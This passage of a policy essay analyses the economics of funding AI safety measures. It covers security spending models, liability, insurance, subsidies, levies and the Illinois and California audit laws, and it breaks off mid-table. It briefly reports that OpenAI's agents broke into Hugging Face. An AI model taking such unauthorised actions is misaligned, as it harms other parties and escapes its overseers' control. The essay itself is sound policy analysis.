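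Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that such motives would lead companies to invest the right amount in a product's safety if markets worked well and both companies and customers knew how much harm to expect from it. The authors, who were all at OpenAI, add that people at AI companies also care about the effects of their work. The paper mostly treats companies as if only profit mattered, because this gives a kind of worst case.

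### Harm to other people

A flat owner who doesn't care about his neighbours may still buy a smoke alarm, because a fire would burn his own flat too. With AI, people who have no dealings with the developer may bear nearly the whole loss, which would give the developer less reason to pay for safety. If someone uses a chatbot to attack a hospital, for example, the patients were probably never the developer's customers.

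The patients could sue in principle, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with such cases. Victims may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and the developer, the firm that built the application and the user may all share responsibility. Companies have the least reason to prevent harm that appears late, affects many people slightly or can't be clearly traced to them.

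### The Gordon-Loeb model

A model of security spending that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002 shows how far apart the private and public answers can be. A company expects to lose some amount to security breaches and can spend z million dollars to reduce that loss. With convenient numbers, its total cost in millions of dollars is

total cost = loss / (0.04z + 1) + z

The first term is the remaining expected loss, and the second is security spending. The 0.04 sets how effective that spending is, so the first $25 million halves the loss and the next $50 million halves it again.

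The company should keep spending as long as another dollar removes more than a dollar of expected loss. It reaches the stopping point when

(0.04z + 1)² = 0.04 × loss

If the company expects to lose $100 million, the right-hand side is 4, so 0.04z + 1 must equal 2 and the best spending is $25 million. If outsiders expect to lose another $800 million from the same breaches, society's total expected loss is $900 million. The right-hand side is then 36, and the best spending is $125 million.

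| Spending on security | Company's remaining loss | Society's remaining loss | Company's total cost | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100m | $900m | $100m | $900m |
| $25m | $50m | $450m | **$75m** | $475m |
| $75m | $25m | $225m | $100m | $300m |
| $125m | $17m | $150m | $142m | **$275m** |
| $200m | $11m | $100m | $211m | $300m |

When the company spends $25 million on security, another dollar saves it one dollar and saves society nine. Raising spending to $125 million would bring society a net gain of $200 million, but the company's total cost would be $142 million, more than it would lose with no security at all. Better managers would not close this gap, because $25 million is already the best amount for a company that stands to lose $100 million. In this example, a company whose own expected loss is $25 million or less would buy no security, however much outsiders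 stand to lose.

Even with this gap, a public dollar can add less than a dollar of security spending, because the company can cut its own. Suppose a government gives the company $50 million for security, with no conditions on the company's own spending. The company will withdraw its $25 million, since beyond $50 million another dollar of security saves it only about 44 cents. Total spending rises from $25 million to $50 million, so the grant's additionality is 50%.

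Gordon and Loeb also found that, for two broad families of curves, the best spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss (exactly 1/e). This is a ceiling, though people sometimes treat it as a recommended budget. With the curve used here, the share never rises above 25%, and it is only 14% at the social optimum. A company that expects to lose $100 million and considers only its own losses would spend at most $37 million under any curve in those families, far below the social optimum of $125 million in the example.

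The 37% ceiling depends on security improving gradually as spending rises. If a $60 million building project would prevent a $100 million loss entirely, and half the project would prevent none of it, the company should spend the $60 million. Protecting model weights from the most capable states is partly like this, since a thief needs only one open route. Funders therefore shouldn't treat the ceiling as a limit on what top-level security could be worth.

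Executives seem to ignore externalities, much as the model assumes. In a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), Gordon, Loeb and colleagues interviewed senior executives and found that they gave little, if any, weight to losses outside the company. Most described risk as an expected loss, but the firms in a follow-up survey found future losses difficult to estimate.

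Many companies seem to wait for a breach before spending more on security. In case studies of Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, Gordon and colleagues found that firms increased their security spending immediately and substantially after a major breach. The breaches often hurt that year's earnings and led to changes among senior executives. But the long-term financial effect, for instance on the share price, was usually not significant, so the firms were punished less than a theory based on reputation would predict.

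These cases are more than ten years old, and none of the four companies was an AI developer. Still, OpenAI began monitoring all its models' work with tools only in August 2026, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. If developers behave like the companies in the case studies, public money for monitoring that arrives soon after an incident is likely to pay for things the company has already decided to buy. In a year without an incident, it would probably add more to what the company buys anyway.

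### Losses larger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Even if a court took everything it owned, $800 billion would remain unpaid. Society's expected loss is $20 billion a year, but the shareholders' is at most $4 billion. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof* because it can't pay the full judgment against it. Askell and colleagues expect this limit to make companies give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

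The limit also affects which kinds of safety a company prefers. Halving the chance of the disaster saves society $10 billion a year and the shareholders $2 billion. Halving the damage, from $1 trillion to $500 billion, also saves society $10 billion a year but saves the shareholders nothing, because the company goes bankrupt in either case. Companies therefore have especially weak private incentives to limit a disaster already under way, such as by warning the authorities quickly or helping other companies contain a runaway agent.

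The prospect of a government bailout has a similar effect, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout finds that market forces keep companies reasonably careful about small risks and accidents involving their products' users, but do much less to make them careful about catastrophes that harm other people. Overconfidence among the founders of young companies worsens the problem. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that the right kind of compulsory insurance could correct part of it.

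AI developers also share a reputation. Trout compares the possible effect of a major AI accident with that of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident that damaged public trust in nuclear power. If such an accident cost each of five developers $1 billion in lost business, a developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard would count its own $1 billion loss but not the others' $4 billion.

### Knowledge that competitors can copy

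Suppose a new method of finding backdoors in models costs $20 million to develop and would save each of five developers $10 million. No developer will pay for it alone, because that developer would lose $10 million. If all five had the method, they would save $50 million in total, which is $30 million more than it costs to develop.

If the five developers split the cost, each would pay $4 million and come out $6 million ahead. But a developer that stays out and copies the method later gains the full $10 million, and the other four would still benefit from going ahead at $5 million each. All five therefore have a reason to stay out and let the others pay. If three do, the remaining two can only break even, and the project probably won't go ahead.

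One developer could instead pay the $20 million and sell the method to the other four for $6 million each. Including its own saving of $10 million, it would make a profit of $14 million. This works for software that buyers can't easily reproduce, but not for an idea that fits into a paragraph, since anyone who has read the paragraph no longer needs to buy the idea.

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private companies invest too little in invention because others can copy ideas. *Position* (2025) applies his argument to AI safety research and proposes that leading developers should have to release small versions of their models for outsiders to study. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes a similar argument about training data that improves model safety, but adds that the free-riding depends on how safety affects what customers buy. A developer whose customers pay extra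 for a safe model may want better safety data than its competitors have, and may pay for it.

That developer also has a reason to keep the data secret. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends federal money for research that companies have no commercial reason to prioritise or to publish. Failing to prioritise research and failing to publish it are different problems. If a company would have done the research anyway but kept the results to itself, a grant that requires publication still adds something, but it should cost much less than the research because the public is paying only for the release of the results.

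In *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to fund research on making AI reliable, gives two explanations for slow progress in that research: competition pushes companies to spend on more capable models instead, and the research is extremely difficult. Only the first is a market failure, and publicly funded researchers may also fail to solve a problem that a rich company's researchers could not. ARI points out that American government funding increased innovation in biotechnology without crowding out private investment. That is encouraging, but a biotechnology company can often turn public research into a patented product, and much of the knowledge needed for AI safety would be harder to sell.

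### Tsoy's model of providers and clients

Many businesses use AI that another company built, so more than one company can pay to make it safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market with one AI provider and several client firms that compete with one another. The clients might be travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, not the provider, loses reputation or pays the fine.

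The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training that benefits every client.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over the fee.
3. Each client chooses how much extra safety training to buy for its own version of the model.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Tsoy solves the model backwards, because each company anticipates how later decisions will depend on its own. Each client has a target level of safety and buys only the part the provider hasn't supplied. If the target is 100 units and the provider supplies 60, the client buys 40. If the provider then raises its contribution to 80, the client cuts back to 20 and the product is no safer than before. The provider makes the product safer only if it supplies more than 100 units.

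The clients' target tends to be higher than the one that would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from the others. Part of its gain is therefore the other agencies' loss. With five clients whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), his formulas imply that competitors lose 57 cents for every dollar of profit a client gains from lower accident costs. If accident costs fall in inverse proportion to safety training, each client's target is about 53% above the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

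This is "overinvestment" only from the industry's point of view. If consumers' benefit from lower prices and higher output is included, the same five clients invest about 3% less than the best level. They would invest slightly more than that level if the similarity of their products were 0.6 instead of 0.5. Neither comparison counts the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

The provider, by contrast, has already paid for its safety work by the time it bargains over fees, and the fees give it only a share of what the clients save. Suppose $10 million of safety work would save the clients $16 million. A provider that gets half of the saving through its fees recovers $8 million and loses $2 million, so it doesn't do the work, even though it and its clients would together gain $6 million. The clients would be willing to cover the provider's loss as a group, but they have no way to do so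 when each bargains separately.

Tsoy concludes only that the provider may underinvest, because other forces can offset its incentive to do so. The provider's safety work helps every client, so the return on that work grows with the number of clients. With enough clients, the provider may do so much that they buy no extra safety. It also invests more when clients pay by subscription than when they pay for each use.

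| Policy | Effect on safety in Tsoy's model | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for clients' products | Rises if the minimum is above the clients' own target | Lowers profits; clients may give up AI if it is too strict |
| Audits that hold the provider to a minimum | Never falls, but rises only if the minimum takes total safety above its existing level | The provider may leave the market if it is too strict |
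| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits may slow the adoption of AI |
| Subsidy to clients | Rises while clients are buying safety themselves | Needs public money |
| Subsidy to the provider | Rises once clients have stopped buying their own | Needs public money |
| Moving existing liability from clients to the provider | No change | The provider passes the cost back through higher fees |

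If clients are still buying safety, a modest subsidy to the provider lets the clients spend less and leaves the product as safe as before. It can still raise the companies' combined profit, because the provider can do once what every client would otherwise do separately. Tsoy suggests that taxes on the companies could then pay for part of the subsidy. This subsidy may be sensible industrial policy, but a government shouldn't count it as a reduction in risk.

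These results come from equations, not from data on companies. Tsoy assumes that clients are alike, enforcement is perfect and extra safety training doesn't make the AI model less useful. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which has a single client and a different cost curve, weak safety regulation can make AI less safe.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, which is the model's most important limitation for a government. It covers smaller errors that become less frequent as companies collect more training data. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that doesn't invent cancellation rules, but almost no reason to pay for one that refuses to help with a pathogen, since its customers are unlikely to ask. Tsoy's "overinvestment" is therefore no argument against public spending on biological or cyber risks.

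### Does safety sell?

Some would object that companies need little public help because customers reward safe products. They can point to the competition between Tsoy's clients, and to OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results even though the release was presumably worth a lot of money. A developer that expects to sell to the same banks and hospitals for many years has a strong interest in not embarrassing them.

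Customers can reward safety only if they can tell which product is safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. A customer comparing scores would have seen no reason to avoid the warm models, and might well have enjoyed talking to them more.

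Tsoy's clients compete by becoming safer, whereas Askell and colleagues expect competition to make developers less careful. The results differ because Tsoy assumes that safety training lowers clients' costs and doesn't delay their products, while Askell and colleagues assume that careful development takes longer and that the first company to release a new system gains an advantage. A developer that stops for more tests may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that releasing first may not be an advantage, because later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes.

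Drug companies are also in a hurry, but they haven't abandoned safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. If so, the example shows only that safety can be profitable under the right rules. Leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted some common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

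Customers will probably pay for safety measures that prevent failures they notice and suffer from themselves. The argument that they will pay to prevent harm to strangers is much less convincing. The measures that governments might fund differ greatly in which of these harms they prevent.

### Private returns, item by item

In the table below, a high private return means a well-run developer would buy most of the item without public money. A medium return means it would buy some, but clearly less than the public would want, and a low return means it would buy little or none. These grades are judgements based on who bears the loss, whether customers can see the benefit and whether competitors can copy the result. Figures for developers' in-house spending on each item would be better evidence.

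Public money for an item with a low grade is unlikely to crowd out company spending, but the item may still be a poor purchase. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which examines where companies are likely to concentrate their safety research, leaves funders to judge whether an approach is promising, whether it could do harm and whether the recipient is suited to the work.

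| Measure | Item | Private return | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Reliability tests of a company's own product | High | Customers notice failures and leave |
| Evaluation | Tests of a company's own model for dangerous biological or cyber skills | Medium | They help avoid scandals and lawsuits, but most of the harm would fall on strangers |
| Evaluation | Shared test methods and secret task sets | Low | Competitors benefit without paying |
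| Evaluation | Research on models that recognise tests | Low to medium | A developer needs trustworthy results, but success is uncertain and others can copy it |
| Evaluation | Neutral tests that use classified information | Low | Companies lack the access, and CNAS argues that government can provide the neutrality |
| Security hardening | Basic protection of accounts, servers and weights (SL1 and SL2) | High | It is ordinary good practice and protects the company's own secrets |
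| Security hardening | Protection of weights from criminal groups and insiders (SL3) | Medium to high | Theft would cost the company its lead, but misuse of the stolen model would mostly hurt others |
| Security hardening | Protection of weights from the most capable states (SL5) | Low to medium | It is expensive and slows research, and much of the benefit is national security |
| Security hardening | Research on detecting backdoors and poisoned data | Low | Customers can't see the difference, and competitors can copy the methods |
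| Security hardening | Preventing ordinary outages | High | Revenue stops when the service does |
| Monitoring | Detecting payment fraud and stolen accounts | High | The company loses money directly |
| Monitoring | Watching a company's own agents at work | Medium, higher after an incident | Agents can damage the company's systems, but also other people's |
| Monitoring | Research on cheaper detectors | Medium | It cuts the company's own computing bill, but published methods help competitors too |
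| Monitoring | Reporting near misses to a shared authority | Low | The company that reports takes the legal risk, and the others get the lesson |
| Monitoring | Tracking misuse of open models across the internet | Low | No single company earns enough from it to cover the cost |

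## Choosing between subsidy, mandate, liability and public provision

Companies will buy too little of a safety measure if its private return is low, but that doesn't mean taxpayers should pay for it. A government can also require the measure by law, make companies pay for the harm they cause, or do the work itself. Several of these policies can produce the same amount of safety but differ in who pays for it.

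### Who pays for the same security

In the Gordon-Loeb example, the company spends $25 million on security, although $125 million would be best for society. A mandate could require it to spend $125 million. Full liability would make it compensate outsiders for their losses, so it would consider the whole $900 million at stake and choose to spend $125 million. A subsidy could achieve the same result, but it would have to cover eight-ninths of the cost, because the last dollar of security saves the company only about 11 cents.

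| Policy | Security spending | Company's total cost | Taxpayers' cost | Outsiders' uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25m | $75m | $0 | $400m |
| Mandate | $125m | $142m | $0 | $133m |
| Full liability | $125m | $275m | $0 | $0 |
| Subsidy of eight-ninths | $125m | $31m | $111m | $133m |

Under the last three policies, the total cost to society is $275 million, not counting the cost of inspectors, courts and raising taxes. The subsidy leaves the company $44 million better off than it would be with no policy, even though its weak security causes the problem.

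The policies also require different knowledge. To write the mandate, a regulator must know that $125 million is about the right amount and must check that the company spends it. A court applying liability doesn't need to know the right amount, but victims have to show where the harm came from. If they could trace only half of their losses to the company, it would have $500 million at stake and would spend about $87 million on security.

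### When each instrument fits

A subsidy suits work that benefits many people but is hard to charge for. Research on detecting backdoors is an example, since competitors can copy the method once it is public. A mandate would work poorly because a regulator can't order a company to make a discovery. ARI compares this kind of research to the Human Genome Project, which was publicly funded and which ARI says created public goods for later breakthroughs to build on.

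A mandate suits measures that the company creating the risk can afford and an inspector can verify. Basic protection of model weights meets both conditions. Its cost is ordinary for a large technology company, and an inspector can check whether staff logins require two-factor authentication. SL5, which is meant to protect against the most capable states, is a poor candidate for now because experts still disagree about what would work.

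Liability works best when victims can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can pay for it. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the customer can probably use the logs to trace what happened, and the developer can cover the loss. Neither condition is likely to hold for an epidemic that began with a chatbot's advice.

Public provision, in which government staff do the work, makes sense when the work requires independence from the industry or access to secret information. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, from the history of railroads, financial markets and the internet, that there are some things only government can do. Testing a model against classified knowledge of biological weapons is probably one of them.

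Some measures need two instruments. Near-miss reporting needs a mandate, because reporting exposes a company to legal risk, and it also needs a public body to read the reports. Other measures, such as preventing ordinary outages, need no instrument. Where several instruments would work, a government should usually try liability or a mandate before a subsidy, since both leave the cost with the company that creates the risk.

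### Insurance as private regulation

Liability is a weaker deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Compulsory insurance can restore some of the deterrent by turning a remote chance of bankruptcy into a yearly premium, which gives a developer a reason to be careful now if doing so lowers the premium.

Insurance can also make companies more careless because someone else will pay for an accident, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Trout asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can, for example, inspect clients, charge riskier ones higher premiums and refuse cover to companies that don't follow certain practices. Some also pay for research. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safer technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. They could coordinate fairly easily because three insurers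 held 80% of the market.

The number of insurers matters because it determines how the savings are divided. In the earlier example of a $20 million method for finding backdoors, a single insurer covering all five developers would pay $50 million less in claims. Five competing insurers with one developer each would have the same free-riding problem as the developers.

Trout expects insurers to put more effort into prevention when their clients are large companies, liability law is clear and strict, and the policy covers very large losses. An insurer that could face one enormous claim can't rely on learning from a series of small ones first. A mutual, which is owned by the companies it insures, has an especially direct interest in prevention. Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate that would encourage the leading developers to form a specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a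 mutual. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, because they leave the risk with that company.

Trout argues that such an insurer could pay for a good deal of safety research, perhaps including dangerous-capability evaluations and methods of controlling untrustworthy AI agents. Basic research is harder for it to fund because the upfront costs are large and competitors also benefit from the results. Concentrating the insurance market would reduce both problems, but an insurer still wouldn't fund a speculative new way of building AI that is unrelated to its clients' existing products. Trout, who works in insurance himself, calls public grants "essential" for that kind of research.

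Insurance leaves other gaps. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $10 billion saves nothing if a safeguard cuts the damage from a disaster from $1 trillion to $500 billion. Insurance also does little about deliberate attacks, since criminals don't insure themselves against the harm they intend to do. And an insurer can save money by winning lawsuits instead of preventing accidents. Trout cites research finding that some cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden, a practice that would undermine near-miss reporting. The AI insurance policies on sale when he wrote in 2025 covered only small and medium accidents involving products, so most of insurance's effect on catastrophic risk remains a prediction.

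### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois has come closest to a real mandate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York only require such developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

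In the Illinois audit, the auditor checks whether the developer has written and published a safety framework, followed it and met the Act's other disclosure rules. The audit doesn't test the model, and a company could follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous one. The framework must address ten subjects, including protection of unreleased weights and risks from the company's internal use of its models, but the Act sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. Because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, the developer's lawyers have a reason to keep its promises modest.

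The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the Gordon-Loeb example, ignoring the mandate would save the company $67 million a year, so a developer with similar costs could pay many such fines and still save money. The larger deterrent may be embarrassment, because the developer has to publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer is allowed to remove trade secrets and security details first, and no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, as DLA Piper (2026) points out. The attorney general may therefore have to decide whether to sue without seeing everything the auditor found.

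The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. These rules are useful, but the Act doesn't stop a dissatisfied developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. An auditor who earns $5 million a year from a client and hopes to keep it for five more years could lose $25 million in fees if the client leaves. Few developers will meet the revenue threshold, so an auditor who loses a client may struggle to replace it.

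There may be too few auditors to carry out mandatory audits of AI developers. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that Illinois's audit law describes a profession that doesn't exist yet. Public money could make such a mandate work by paying for standards and training that all auditors can use.

California is trying to regulate AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to join a public registry, funded by fees that auditors pay, according to the text of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not audit systems they helped to build, and they must disclose in their reports any important gaps in their access. The agency that runs the registry can remove auditors who break the rules.

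An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. That is much weaker protection in a field where AI companies pay far more than most other employers. The law also doesn't require any company to be audited. A companion law, SB 813, sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, as CIO Dive reported.

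A state could protect evaluators better by assigning them from a registry and paying them from pooled company fees. Companies would still bear the cost but could no longer replace a strict evaluator. Neither Illinois nor California does this.

### Voluntary audits and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees both sets of findings. The accord has no legal force or penalties, no federal agency supervises it, and it does not specify in detail what an auditor should test.

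The signatories later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first review by their board committees by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The government's new Super Intelligence Force had 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), so its report should come at about the same time as that first review.

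If a board reads an unfavorable audit and goes ahead anyway, the accord provides no further step. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. She heads a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but her question is fair. The accord may still help by giving auditors a year of practice before Illinois requires their work.

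In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also pledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could see how a company uses a model before release and notice failures that would never appear in a published report. But the evaluator would depend on the company for daily access, which the company could withdraw because the arrangement is voluntary.

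| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The government, though companies decide what access to give | The institute tells the company, which decides what to change |
| Illinois audits | The developer | The developer, within independence rules | A redacted report becomes public; the attorney general can seek fines for violations |
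| California's registry | Auditors fund the registry, and companies pay for their audits | The company, from the registry | The company receives the report; the registry law imposes no penalty on it |
| White House accord | The company | The company | The board committee oversees repairs |
| Embedded evaluators | No law settles this | The company that admits them | The company decides, unless the finding breaks another law |

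Of these, only Britain's institute has evaluators who don't need the developer's business. Its testers can still lose access to a model after an unwelcome finding, and they face political pressure, since a government that wants AI companies to invest in the country may not want a public dispute with one. Even so, public provision suits tests such as the anthrax experiment, which need both independence and secrecy. Routine tests of a company's own product are a poor fit, and the company should pay for them.

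The arrangements could complement one another. The institute could develop a secret test, a law could require developers to take it, and registered auditors could check that they fixed what it found. At present, a developer can pass its Illinois audit without taking the institute's test. Federal legislators have also considered independent audits, according to DLA Piper. If a federal law sets equivalent requirements, Illinois can let developers comply with that law instead, so they would not need two sets of auditors.

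### What each form of subsidy rewards

Even where a subsidy is the right instrument, its form affects what the public gets.

| Form | What it rewards | How a recipient can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A convincing proposal | Present work it had already planned as new safety research |
| Tax credit | Reported spending | Relabel the time of engineers who were improving the product anyway |
| Prize | A result that meets a published criterion | Tune the entry to the criterion and neglect everything else |
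| Computing credits | Use of computers | Run safety work on the free machines and move its own to product development |
| Advance purchase | Delivery of a product that meets a specification | Lobby for a specification that its existing product already meets |

A tax credit is the easiest option to exploit by relabeling other work as safety, because safety work and product improvement overlap. Trout points out that a company that stops its model inventing facts has made it both safer and easier to sell. Suppose a developer already spends $100 million a year on safety, and the government offers a 25% credit. The developer relabels $60 million of ordinary engineering as safety and adds $20 million of new safety work. It claims the credit on $180 million and receives $45 million, so taxpayers pay $2.25 for each dollar of new safety work.

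If the tax credit covered only spending above last year's $100 million, it would cost $20 million, or $1 for each new dollar of safety spending. If no other work were relabelled as safety, it would cost 25 cents for each new dollar. A tax office could ask for time records and check a sample, but its inspectors would have to judge whether an engineer was working on safety or improving a chatbot. A grant for a named project is easier to check because the funder can ask for the finished tool.

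A funder that offers a prize pays only for success, but entrants must find the money for their attempts. If a university group has a 20% chance of winning a $10 million prize, the expected value is $2 million, so a group that needs $3 million to compete should not enter. A large developer might enter with work it has already done. Prizes therefore suit problems that have a clear criterion for success and that small teams can afford to attempt.

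FAS recommends matching the form of funding to how mature the technology is. Fast grants suit basic research, where nobody can specify the result in advance. FAS notes that an earlier American fast-grant scheme linked more than 10% of its projects to "transformative" results. Where engineers can define the goal, as with a secure system for training large models, FAS suggests focused research organisations and advance purchase commitments. Focused research organisations are independent teams set up to solve one technical problem. In an advance purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a product if someone makes it. Taxpayers pay nothing if everyone fails, but a company will invest only if it trusts the government to keep its promise several years later.

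### Should profitable developers receive subsidies?

Subsidising even a rich developer can be reasonable. The public benefits from the extra protection whatever the company's profits are, and sometimes only the developer can provide it, because only the developer has the model, the logs and the servers. If a government wants weights protected against foreign spies to a level well beyond the company's own interest, it is in effect buying national defence. A subsidy can also influence developers outside a government's jurisdiction. Britain would struggle to dictate how an American developer runs its data centres in America, but it could pay the developer to change them. Subsidies can also take effect sooner than legislation. Illinois passed its law in 2026, and the first audits aren't due until 2028.

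However, the developer receives the profits from its models and can usually afford to make them safer. The subsidy in the first table paid the company for reducing harm it was causing. If developers come to expect such payments, they may put off safety work in the hope that the public will pay for it later, so subsidies could crowd out private spending before any are paid.

Profit is also a poor test of need. Trout describes many AI developers as start-ups running at enormous losses despite large revenues. A company that loses billions because investors are funding its growth isn't poor in the way a university laboratory is, and its losses shouldn't qualify it for public money. Funders should ask what the company would do without the subsidy and whether the law could require the work instead.

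For most safety measures, the case against subsidy is stronger. Exceptions should be limited to work that goes beyond what the law could reasonably demand, that the company also contributes to, and that produces something others can use. Protection against the most capable states could qualify if the public paid only the extra cost and the developer shared its security designs with other companies that need them.

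Under FAS's proposed research consortium, the government would pay for staff and administration, while companies would contribute access to their models, computing credits and engineers. The companies would keep full commercial rights to the results, and the government would receive unlimited rights only for its own purposes. A competitor might be unable to use a safety method that taxpayers had helped to develop. FAS suggests a patent pool as an alternative, in which one agreement gives companies access to all the patents. For safety research, the public should probably insist on a free licence for everyone.

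### A levy on developers

A levy on the large developers could pay for shared safety work without a taxpayer subsidy to the industry. If their combined annual revenue were $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, more than Britain's AI Security Institute currently receives. It would also solve the free-riding problem in the backdoor example, because no developer could opt out.

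Illinois already has a small levy. Each large developer must pay its share of what the state spends on administering SB 315, and if the fees fall short, the state can recover the difference in a later year. The money covers administration, so it won't fund research or a testing laboratory.

The choice of what to tax affects which developers escape the levy. A levy on revenue misses a developer that gives its model away, even though anyone can download the model and misuse it. A levy on computing power would catch that developer but might miss one that trains a dangerous model with very little computing power. A flat levy of either kind doesn't reward a careful company, because it pays as much as a careless one of the same size. The government could offer a discount for good audit results, as an insurer would, but that would give developers another reason to look for a lenient auditor.

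Levies can also make a testing body dependent on the developers that fund it. Developers that dislike its findings can threaten to campaign against the levy. They may also claim that they have already paid for safety and cut their own spending, so a levy should add to legal requirements instead of replacing them. One safeguard is to separate collection from spending. California will put its auditors' fees into a special fund, and the agency that runs the registry will need the legislature's approval to spend the money.

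## Building the ranking: a worked example

Once a government has decided which safety measures deserve public money at all, it has to compare them with one another. The comparison takes seven steps:

1. Choose one hazard and one period, and use them for every programme.
2. Describe what each programme would do with its next increment of money.
3. Estimate how much that work would lower the expected loss.
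4. Multiply the benefit by the programme's additionality.
5. Subtract the costs, including those that don't appear in the budget.
6. Check whether any programme's benefit depends on another programme.
7. Rank the programmes, or combinations of them, by what is left.

The benefit of additional funding matters because a programme with a good record may already have done its most useful work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research that explains models' behaviour from their internal workings, recommends that before spending heavily on this research, investors estimate how much safety the extra spending would add and compare that with other uses of the same resources. It warns that too much spending on the research could leave AI systems less safe overall if the money comes out of measures that reduce risk sooner.

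### Three programmes and one hazard

All the numbers in this example are invented. The hazard is a 2% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, an expected loss of $20 billion a year. A government has three proposals, each costing $100 million a year. The security programme would help developers protect model weights from criminals and insiders. The monitoring programme would help developers watch more of their AI agents' work. The evaluation programme would build shared tests, with secret tasks, for every developer.

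The risk reductions for each measure were worked out earlier. The additionality figures reflect that a developer would probably buy most of the security, about half of the monitoring and little of the shared testing for itself.

| Programme | Risk reduction | Benefit if all the work is additional | Additionality | Benefit that public money adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 3% | $600m | 0.3 | $180m |
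| Monitoring | 1.5% | $300m | 0.5 | $150m |
| Evaluations | 1.25% | $250m | 0.8 | $200m |

Adjusting for additionality moves evaluations from last place to first, but only narrowly. If security's additionality were 34% instead of 30%, its added benefit would be $204 million, more than that of evaluations. No funder can estimate additionality that precisely, so on these numbers the two programmes are practically tied.

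Multiplying by additionality is also a shortcut. It assumes that the work public money adds is as useful per dollar as the work the company would have done anyway, but a sensible company does the most useful work first. In the Gordon-Loeb example, a $50 million grant had an additionality of 50%. The first $50 million of security saves society $600 million, so the shortcut gives the grant a benefit of $300 million. The actual benefit was $150 million, because the company would have bought the first, more effective $25 million of security anyway.

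A funder can reduce this error by counting only the benefit of spending beyond what the company already spends. In the same example, adding $50 million to the company's $25 million would save society $225 million. Half of that is about $110 million, which is closer to the truth and errs on the side of caution.

### Money that companies keep

Of the $100 million for the security programme, $70 million replaces spending by developers. This moves $70 million from taxpayers to developers without a loss to society as a whole. Only the other $30 million pays for extra work, by engineers who could have been doing something else.

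Raising the $100 million has a cost of its own. Taxes discourage some work and investment, so society loses more than the government collects. If that loss is 25 cents for each dollar raised, then

net benefit = additionality × (benefit − cost) − 0.25 × cost

For security this is 0.3 × ($600 million − $100 million) − $25 million, or $125 million.

| Programme | Added benefit minus the $100m budget | Net benefit to society |
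|---|---|---|
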